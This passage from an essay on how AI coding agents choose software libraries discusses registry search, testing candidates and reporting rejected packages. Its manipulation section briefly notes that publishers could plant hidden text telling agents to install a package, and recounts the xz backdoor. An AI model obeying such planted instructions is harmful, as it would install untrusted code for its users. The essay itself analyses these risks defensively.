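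### Searching before choosing

An agent could search npm for date libraries before choosing one. Developers can already ask for this in their standing instructions, for example by telling the agent to compare three packages, including one released in the past year. But if npm ranks results by downloads, a new package will stay near the bottom. Publishers will tailor their descriptions to rank higher if npm instead ranks packages by how well their descriptions match the request.

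A better comparison would run the same tests on each candidate. For the date libraries, one test with the right time zone would reveal the incumbent's fault. Testing takes more time and computing power, and the agent would need to run unknown code somewhere it couldn't do damage. The extra work makes more sense for a package that will handle every appointment than for one that formats a single label.

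Agents could also tell developers which packages they considered and why they rejected the others. A developer who saw "newer library rejected because it has few downloads" might decide to try it. People who read little of an agent's output would probably miss the message, but AI companies could still help maintainers by publishing how often agents consider and reject each package. A newcomer that agents never consider needs to become easier to find, while one they often reject may need better documentation or design.

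*The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* measures whether a single library gets more than half of agents' choices. Researchers could test these remedies by repeating that measurement with and without a registry search. If the options included a good library released in the past year, the comparison would show whether searching helps newcomers.

### The risk of manipulation

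If agents relied more on documentation and search results, publishers would have more reason to manipulate what agents read. A dishonest publisher could invent favourable comparisons or use hidden text on a page to tell agents to install the package. Sharing revenue by use would add to the temptation, because every extra install would bring in money.

Testing can check whether a package handles time zones as claimed, but it may miss code written to start stealing passwords months later. If agents responded to that risk by ignoring every package without a long record, they would also hurt honest newcomers. A waiting period of a few weeks, during which security companies could examine a new package, would be much easier on its maintainer than a requirement that thousands of other projects already depend on it.

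A long record doesn't guarantee safety either. Seldo gives the example of xz, a compression library on almost every Linux machine. In 2024, an engineer discovered a backdoor in it. A fake contributor had spent two years persuading its only maintainer, an unpaid volunteer, to hand over control. An agent that trusted only established packages would have accepted the compromised library.
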